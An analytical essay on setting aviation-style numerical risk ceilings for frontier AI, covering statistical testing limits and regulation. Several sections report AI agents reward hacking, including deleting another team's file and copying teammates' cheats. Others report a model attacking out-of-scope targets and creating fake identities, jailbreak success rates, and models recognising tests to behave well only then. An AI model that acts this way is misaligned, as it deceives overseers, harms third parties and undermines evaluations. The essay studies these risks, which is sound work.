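Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024), in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, cite 10⁻⁹ per flight hour as an example of a risk threshold, which is a limit on how likely a stated harm may be. An AI threshold might cap the increase in the probability that criminals use a model to cause a given amount of economic damage, but they name no figure. They think twelve months could be a suitable period, though it would miss a biological weapon that took several years to develop. Companies would estimate the risk from incident data, expert judgment and models of how a capability could lead to harm. They would use the estimates mainly to set capability thresholds, which define the abilities that trigger extra safeguards.

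*Bounding the Black Box* (Levy and Perl, 2026) proposes that a regulator set an acceptable failure probability and the range of inputs it covers, and that the developer show compliance by testing the system on random inputs. Its example is the camera system that triggers a car's emergency brakes, with a limit of 10⁻⁹ per operating hour taken from aviation.

*Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) lists unsolved problems at each stage of managing AI risks but proposes no ceiling. One safety goal it mentions as an example is that no single failure may cause loss of life, which is a design rule that needs no failure rate.

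| Proposal | Quantity limited | Unit | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Koessler and colleagues | Increase in the probability of a stated harm | Possibly a year | Risk models and expert judgment |
| Levy and Perl | Probability of a wrong output within a stated range of inputs | Operating hour | Random sampling and a statistical bound |
| Ziosi and colleagues | None | None | None proposed |

Other industries' limits vary too widely to give frontier AI an obvious figure to copy. Koessler and colleagues report that the accepted probability of an accident that kills 1,000 people ranges from 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻¹¹ a year, a 100,000-fold difference.

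### The lowest rate that sampling can support

Levy and Perl rely on two existing tools, RoMA and gRoMA. RoMA works on one input at a time:

1. Take an image that the network classifies correctly, such as one with a pedestrian in it.
2. Make many randomly altered copies, with changes up to a fixed size.
3. For each copy, record the highest confidence the network gives to any wrong answer.
4. Check whether these scores follow a normal distribution (a bell curve). If they don't, transform them mathematically and check again.
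5. Use the fitted curve to calculate how often a wrong answer would reach the confidence at which the system fails.

The last step can produce a very small probability from a modest sample. Suppose the scores average 0.2 with a standard deviation of 0.05, and the system fails at 0.5. That is six standard deviations above the average, so the curve gives a failure probability of about 10⁻⁹. But the highest score in a sample of a thousand copies is usually only a little over three standard deviations above the average, so the estimate relies on a part of the curve that nobody has observed. If the true standard deviation were 0.055, the failure probability would be 25 times as high. If one altered copy in a million failed for some unrelated reason, the true failure rate would be a thousand times the limit, and the sample would have only a 0.1 percent chance of including such a copy.

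gRoMA repeats the process for a random set of images and averages the results. It then applies Hoeffding's inequality, which limits how far the average of a random sample is likely to be from the true average. For an error of at most t, with a probability α of being wrong, the number of images needed is:

n = ln(1/α) / (2t²)

Levy and Perl say a developer can calculate this number in advance for a limit of 10⁻⁹ at 99 percent confidence, but they don't give the result. It is 4.6 / (2 × 10⁻¹⁸), or 2.3 × 10¹⁸ images. At a million images a second, the test would take about 73,000 years.

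| Images sampled | Lowest limit supported by Hoeffding's inequality (99%) | Lowest limit supported by a pass-or-fail test with no failures (99%) |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 1.5 × 10⁻² | 4.6 × 10⁻⁴ |
| 1 million | 1.5 × 10⁻³ | 4.6 × 10⁻⁶ |
| 1 billion | 4.8 × 10⁻⁵ | 4.6 × 10⁻⁹ |
| 2.3 × 10¹⁸ | 10⁻⁹ | 2 × 10⁻¹⁸ |

The inequality requires so many images because it holds for any set of scores between 0 and 1, and the calculation doesn't use the fact that almost all of these scores are near zero. Levy and Perl acknowledge that it is very conservative. The ordinary zero-failure test needs far fewer images, but still 4.6 billion.

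These figures are also per image, while the proposed limit is per hour. A camera that takes 30 images a second takes 108,000 in an hour. If a single misread image could cause a failure, and errors were independent, the limit for each image would be about 9 × 10⁻¹⁵.

In one check, RoMA estimated that a language model would withstand 94.44 percent of random typing errors, and an exhaustive count gave 94.61 percent. That is accurate enough for a failure rate of around 5 percent, but the difference of 0.17 percentage points is 1.7 million times a limit of 10⁻⁹. On small collision-avoidance networks, the estimates were within 1 percent of exact results. Levy and Perl present the braking system as a proof of concept and report no measured certificate at 10⁻⁹.

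The method also does not cover deliberate attacks or any input outside the agreed range. Language models often fail the test for a normal distribution, and when they do, the formal guarantee no longer holds. Levy and Perl do not claim to have solved the problem for general-purpose models.

### Estimating rare behaviour with fewer tests

Other researchers have tried to estimate how likely rare outputs are without running billions of random tests. Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, asked how often random inputs would make a language model produce one particular word or word fragment. The models were so small that the researchers could run about four billion inputs to establish the true probabilities, which ranged from 10⁻⁹ to 10⁻⁵. Each estimation method was limited to about 65,000 runs.

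Importance sampling was the better method. It searches for inputs that tend to produce the rare output, then reduces the weight of each one according to how much more often the search picked it than random sampling would have. The other method fits a distribution to the model's internal values and extends it into the unobserved tail, much as RoMA does. Both did better than plain random sampling, which would usually produce no rare outputs.

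This is the closest anyone has come to estimating a rate of 10⁻⁹ in a language model, but the target was only whether the model produced a certain word, which a program can check instantly. No program can reliably check whether an answer would help someone cause a disaster, and nobody can specify the distribution of everything users will ask.

In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025), Jones, Tong and colleagues studied larger models and realistic harms, such as help with making dangerous chemicals. Each query has its own probability of producing the unwanted behaviour. They found that the highest probability in a set of queries rises predictably as the set grows, so a small test can forecast how high it will be in a much larger set. The forecasts held for up to a thousand times as many queries as they tested. A developer would therefore need to test about a million queries to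 forecast what would happen over a billion.

That greatly reduces the testing needed, but it depends on the test queries coming from the same mix as the real ones, and attackers would change that mix. Even a forecast within a factor of ten would be too imprecise for a limit that the FAA applies to within a factor of three.

### Aviation's demonstration, part by part

| Aviation has | Closest equivalent for frontier AI in December 2026 |
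|---|---|
| Flight hours | Requests, tasks, agent hours or years, with no agreed choice |
| A list of failure conditions for each aircraft function | Overlapping catalogues of possible harms |
| Failure rates for parts | Rates of misbehaviour in tests, which vary with the test |
| Checks for common causes | Early experiments on agents that influence each other |
| A ban on catastrophic single failures | No binding rule, though some models have several safeguards |
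| Designs that change slowly | New models every few weeks |
| Decades of service with reported hours | Lists of incidents with no record of total use |
| A regulator that can refuse a certificate | Mostly duties to assess and report risks |

### Choosing a unit of exposure

A flight hour is a workable unit because flights resemble each other and the number of people on board limits most of the harm. For AI, the choice of unit changes the meaning of the number. Take an imaginary model that handles a billion requests a day, some of them for agents that together work ten million hours a day:

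| Limit | Catastrophes allowed |
|---|---|
| 10⁻⁹ per request | 365 a year |
| 10⁻⁹ per agent hour | About 4 a year |
| 10⁻⁹ per year of operation | One in a billion years |

Heavy use makes a per-request limit faster to test, since this model would handle three billion requests in three days. But a limit of one catastrophe per billion requests would allow one every day, which makes it useless. If society would accept one catastrophe in a century, showing with 95 percent confidence that the model meets that limit would take about 300 years without one, whether the testers count requests, hours or anything else.

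A ceiling for AI would also need a baseline to compare the risk with. People already commit cyberattacks without AI, so Koessler and colleagues would usually limit the increase in risk that a model causes. It is unclear whether that increase should be measured against a world that already has other companies' models. If it is measured that way, each company could justify a risky release by pointing to its competitors.

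### A list that nobody can complete

A functional hazard assessment starts from an aircraft's functions, but a general-purpose model has no fixed set of functions. Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling*, point out that engineers can specify and bound failure modes in nuclear power and aerospace, but not in frontier AI. Ziosi and colleagues add that most organisations do not systematically list the ways people could misuse their systems.

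Without an agreed list of the ways an AI model could cause a catastrophe, regulators cannot divide a total risk limit among them. For rocket launches, the FAA once allowed a risk of 3 × 10⁻⁵ from each of three hazards, and later replaced these limits with a single limit of 10⁻⁴ for all three. The total stayed almost the same because everyone agreed that there were three hazards. For an AI model, one analyst might list ten ways to cause a catastrophe and another a thousand. If both divided the same total equally, their limits for each way would differ by a factor of 100. The hundred failure conditions behind aviation's figure were also a guess, but an applicant still has to find the actual conditions on its own aircraft.

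The nearest equivalent to a functional hazard assessment is a method by Wisakanto and colleagues, which Jackson and colleagues describe. Assessors work through a model's capabilities, knowledge, access to tools and areas of possible impact, and trace how each could lead to harm. They then give a range for each risk and record their assumptions. The method makes oversights less likely, but it doesn't produce a figure comparable with 10⁻⁹.

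### Why a cheating rate is not a failure rate

Companies and outside testers do measure how often models misbehave. The *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of safety tests by the AI security company Gray Swan, includes a test of reward hacking, in which an agent cheats to complete an ordinary task. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had the lowest rate, cheating in 0.8 percent of runs. Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash had the highest, at 62.8 percent, according to *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026). In one example, an agent that had to free up storage deleted a large file another team was still using.

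The 0.8 percent is the average over 25 scenarios, with five runs of each variant. If each scenario had only one variant, there would be 125 runs, and 0.8 percent would mean the model cheated once. The 95 percent upper bound on the rate would then be nearly 4 percent. More variants would narrow the uncertainty, but the figure would still apply only to the kinds of task tested.

Most cheating is also harmless compared with a plane crash. The rate of catastrophes depends on a second factor:

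P(catastrophe per run) = P(cheating) × P(catastrophe, given cheating)

With a cheating rate of 0.8 percent, the probability of catastrophe stays below 10⁻⁹ only if fewer than one cheating run in eight million ends in catastrophe. Nobody has measured how often cheating runs end that way, and the rate may be rising. According to The Decoder, Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) has warned that cheating could do more damage as models become more capable, even if they cheat no more often.

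The first factor is uncertain as well. *Every Model Cheats* (Kouremetis, 2026) compares three audits of cheating on cybersecurity tests. One found cheating in 0.3 percent of logs, another in 3.4 percent of successful attempts, and Kouremetis's own in 37.1 percent of passes. The audits covered different models and used different denominators, so they don't contradict each other, but an analyst who needs a failure rate could choose any of them. Telling the models not to cheat reduced the rate in his study from 33 percent to 8.5 percent with the strictest wording, but four models cheated more.

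Cheating by AI agents is also harder to detect and count than an airline's engine shutdowns. AISI uses an AI monitor to find cheating and treats the results as lower bounds because the monitor can miss cases. *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (Roth, Bercovich and Efroni, 2026) instead plants loopholes that leave a detectable trace when an agent uses them. This gives a more reliable count for the planted loopholes but is less informative about any others.

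### Safeguards and agents that fail together

A developer could try to reach a low failure rate the way aircraft designers do, by combining several safeguards that each fail fairly often. These might be a model's trained refusals, a filter on its inputs and a second model that checks its work. The developer can multiply their failure rates to get the combined rate only if the safeguards fail independently.

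Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, shows that this assumption can fail badly for agents that share information. He gave AI agents programming problems with one incorrect test, which they could pass only by breaking the rules. Most of the experiments used a single OpenAI model. Of the agents working alone, 7 percent cheated. In teams with a shared record of earlier work, 94 percent of agents cheated if they had seen a teammate's cheat that the system had accepted, compared with 4 percent if they had seen only honest work.

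These figures give a rough idea of the effect on a fault tree. Suppose ten agents work on a problem one after another, and disaster follows only if all ten cheat.

| Assumption | Calculation | Probability that all ten cheat |
|---|---|---|
| Agents cheat independently | 0.07¹⁰ | 3 × 10⁻¹² |
| Each later agent sees an accepted cheat | 0.07 × 0.94⁹ | 4 × 10⁻² |

The independent calculation would pass aviation's limit easily, but it is too low by a factor of about 14 billion.

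An effective checker did not stop agents from cheating. Vaid had an AI reviewer examine each submission, and it approved only one of 172 cheats. But the rejected cheats stayed in the shared record, and 34 percent of the agents who saw them cheated anyway. In networks of 256 agents, 44 percent of those with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2 percent of the rest. When honest agents gave warnings, 12 percent of agents were cheating after three rounds, compared with 30 percent without warnings.

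The effect also has limits. None of the 3,055 agents in the networks cheated when they moved on to a second problem. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 never copied a cheat and reported the faulty test in all 84 cases. Using different models might therefore protect a team, as different flight-control programs are meant to protect an Airbus. But Vaid cites another study in which an earlier Claude model copied cheats far more often than an OpenAI model, so a developer couldn't assume that the same model would be reliable in every setting. Vaid planted the first cheat in most of his experiments, and all the tasks were programming problems, so the results are little help in estimating how often such a chain would start in ordinary use.

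### A single-failure rule for AI

A rule that no single failure may cause a catastrophe can be applied without knowing failure rates. The developer would show that if any one safeguard failed, the others would still prevent a catastrophe.

Some frontier models already have more than one layer of safeguards. In AISI's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026), testers switched off the filters meant to block unauthorised cyber activity to see what the model would attempt. The model attacked targets outside the exercise's permitted scope, and in some cases created fake identities to deceive software developers. These simulations resemble one half of an aviation-style test, with one safeguard removed. The other half would be to assume that the model attempts an attack and show that the filters stop it. If the filters are the only thing preventing an attempt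 from causing serious harm, the system would fail a single-failure rule however good the filters are.

The hard part would be proving that the layers are independent. A filter built from the same model as the system it guards may have the same weaknesses, so one disguised request could get past both. Under the FAA's definition, safeguards count as one unless the applicant can show that they are independent.

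### New models every few weeks

AI developers replace models much faster than manufacturers change aircraft, so experience with one model is weaker evidence about the next. Gray Swan's newest reports include five new models from Google and OpenAI dated between 10 and 18 November 2026.

The changes can be large. AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) compared three OpenAI models on a simulated company network with no deliberately planted weakness. According to EconoTimes' *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra Completes All 12 Tests* (2026), GPT-5.6 Sol failed every attempt, GPT-6 Astra completed 11 before a technical problem stopped the last one, and GPT-6.2 Astra completed all 12. A safety argument based on what GPT-5.6 Sol could not do would not have held for its successors.

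Behaviour also changes between models. In AISI's simulations, GPT-6 Astra made unauthorised attacks more often than GPT-5.6 Sol or GPT-5.5. Littlewood's standard for repaired software counts only the failure-free time since the last change, so an earlier model's failure-free time does not count towards a new model's.

Records of what happens in service are also incomplete. *Documented AI Agent Incidents*, a catalogue by the evaluation organisation METR, lists 44 cases in which agents clearly acted against their users' intentions. Reward Hacking in the Wild's *Your AIs don’t do what you want. This is really bad* contains 3,607 unverified user reports, 121 of which an AI classifier rated as severe. Neither gives the total amount of use. The rate of severe incidents would be about 10⁻⁶ per task if the 121 came from a hundred million agent tasks, or about 10⁻⁸ if they came from ten billion. Both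 figures assume that every severe incident was reported, which is very unlikely.

This is probably the easiest gap to close, since AI companies know how much people use their models. The EU's AI Act already requires developers of the most capable models to report serious incidents. If they also had to report total use, regulators could at least calculate rates for the less serious events, as they do for engine shutdowns.

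### Who could refuse approval

Jackson and colleagues discuss three main instruments for frontier AI: the EU's AI Act, California's SB 53 and the voluntary commitments companies made at a 2024 summit in Seoul. All three call for risk assessments but largely leave the methods open. Unlike an aircraft manufacturer, a developer does not need a certificate under any of them before releasing its product. The EU's code of practice calls for "state of the art" risk modelling without defining it, and companies' own safety frameworks mostly set limits on capabilities.

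China requires security assessments for some AI services. According to Levy and Perl, the most important factor in them is a service's power to influence political debate, so the assessments are a poor model for a limit on deaths.

An AI regulator would also have trouble checking risk estimates. In aviation, the applicant has almost all the relevant data and must show it to the FAA. Koessler and colleagues note that AI companies know what their models can do and how people use them, while governments have the intelligence on potential attackers and society's weak points. Neither can estimate the risk of an attack without the other's information.

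### Attackers and models that recognise tests

The FAA's calculations leave out sabotage, and Levy and Perl's method leaves out attacks. A ceiling for frontier AI with the same exclusions would leave out many of the harms people worry about most.

A random failure rate means little when someone is deliberately looking for failures. In Gray Swan's tests, 2.9 percent of attempts to get help with biological weapons from GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded. If attempts were independent, an attacker would have a 77 percent chance of succeeding at least once in 50 tries. In a public competition in November 2026, 0.3 percent of attempts succeeded against the most resistant model, GPT-6.1 Terra. Under the same assumption, an attacker would have a 78 percent chance of succeeding at least once in 500 tries.

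Someone who gets a forbidden answer from an AI model must still complete several steps to build and release a weapon. Analysts can break the path into these steps, much like a fault tree, and Koessler and colleagues suggest asking different experts about each one: the idea, the materials, the production, the formulation and the release. This makes it harder for one person to steer the result, but the errors multiply, so if each of five estimates is three times too low, the final probability is 243 times too low. The steps are also not independent, since a group that can manage the later ones is more likely to manage the earlier ones.

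A model might also recognise when it is being tested and behave well only then, whereas a pump works the same way on a test rig as in an aircraft. Raman, Madkour and colleagues (2025), in *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence*, treat deception during evaluations as a risk that affects every other category. Suppose a model always behaves well in the tests it recognises. If it recognised every test, the runs would provide no evidence about real use. If it recognised 99 tests in 100, only 30 million of three billion failure-free runs would provide such evidence, and the 95 percent upper bound on the probability of failure per run would be 10⁻⁷ instead of 10⁻⁹.

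### The case for setting a ceiling anyway

Koessler and colleagues know that current risk estimates are unreliable, but still want companies to set thresholds. A company that decides in advance how much risk is too much cannot quietly raise the limit after seeing the result. Setting thresholds in the same units also lets the company compare, for example, the risks from cyberattacks and biological weapons, and spend its safety budget where it does the most good.

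An invented example shows how a ceiling could determine a capability limit. Suppose a company will accept at most a 1 in 10,000 chance a year that its model causes an attack it would not otherwise have expected. The added risk is roughly:

Number of groups that try × increase in each group's chance of success × share that get past the safeguards

If ten groups a year tried and the model without safeguards raised each one's chance of success by one percentage point, the safeguards would have to stop 99.9 percent of them. If the company could show only that its safeguards stop 95 percent, the model without safeguards would have to raise each group's chance by less than 0.02 percentage points. Someone would have to write down each of these numbers, which would let others challenge them, whereas a limit defined only by capability can leave the same assumptions unstated.

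The objection is that none of the inputs has much support. With 3 to 30 groups and an increase of 0.3 to 3 percentage points, the safeguards would need to be anywhere from about 99 to 99.99 percent effective. A company under commercial pressure could choose the inputs that let it release the model. Koessler and colleagues acknowledge this danger. Raman and colleagues warn that estimates for rare events may give a very broad range instead of a clear line, but they still favour "good, not perfect" thresholds with a safety margin.

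Both sides could be right about different ceilings. At 1 in 10,000 a year, people might argue over whether ten or thirty groups would try, but intelligence agencies at least study that question. At one in a billion, the same uncertainties would remain, and each assumption would have to be far more accurate than anyone could check. Koessler and colleagues offer a sensible compromise in which estimates should inform decisions about releasing a model but not settle them until the methods improve.

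### Aircraft software has no measured rate either

A defender of an AI ceiling could reply that aviation doesn't measure every failure rate. Regulators approve flight-control software by judging how its developer built and tested it, even though no one has shown that it fails less than once in a billion hours. They could judge an AI model the same way.

According to Rushby, approval of aircraft software relies on a very small chance that the software is imperfect. For a frontier model, the chance of imperfection is already close to 1, because tests show that even the best models sometimes cheat or give forbidden answers. Safety therefore depends entirely on keeping an imperfect model from failing, and evidence for that can come only from testing or from safeguards around the model.

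Developers also can't trace a frontier model's behaviour to written requirements, which is the same obstacle that arises with learned components in aircraft. Aircraft software does a narrow job inside a system with backups, trained pilots and a regulator that can ground the fleet. A developer could apply more of aviation's argument to a frontier model used in an equally narrow role, with an independent means of stopping it, but very little to the same model released openly to the public with internet access.
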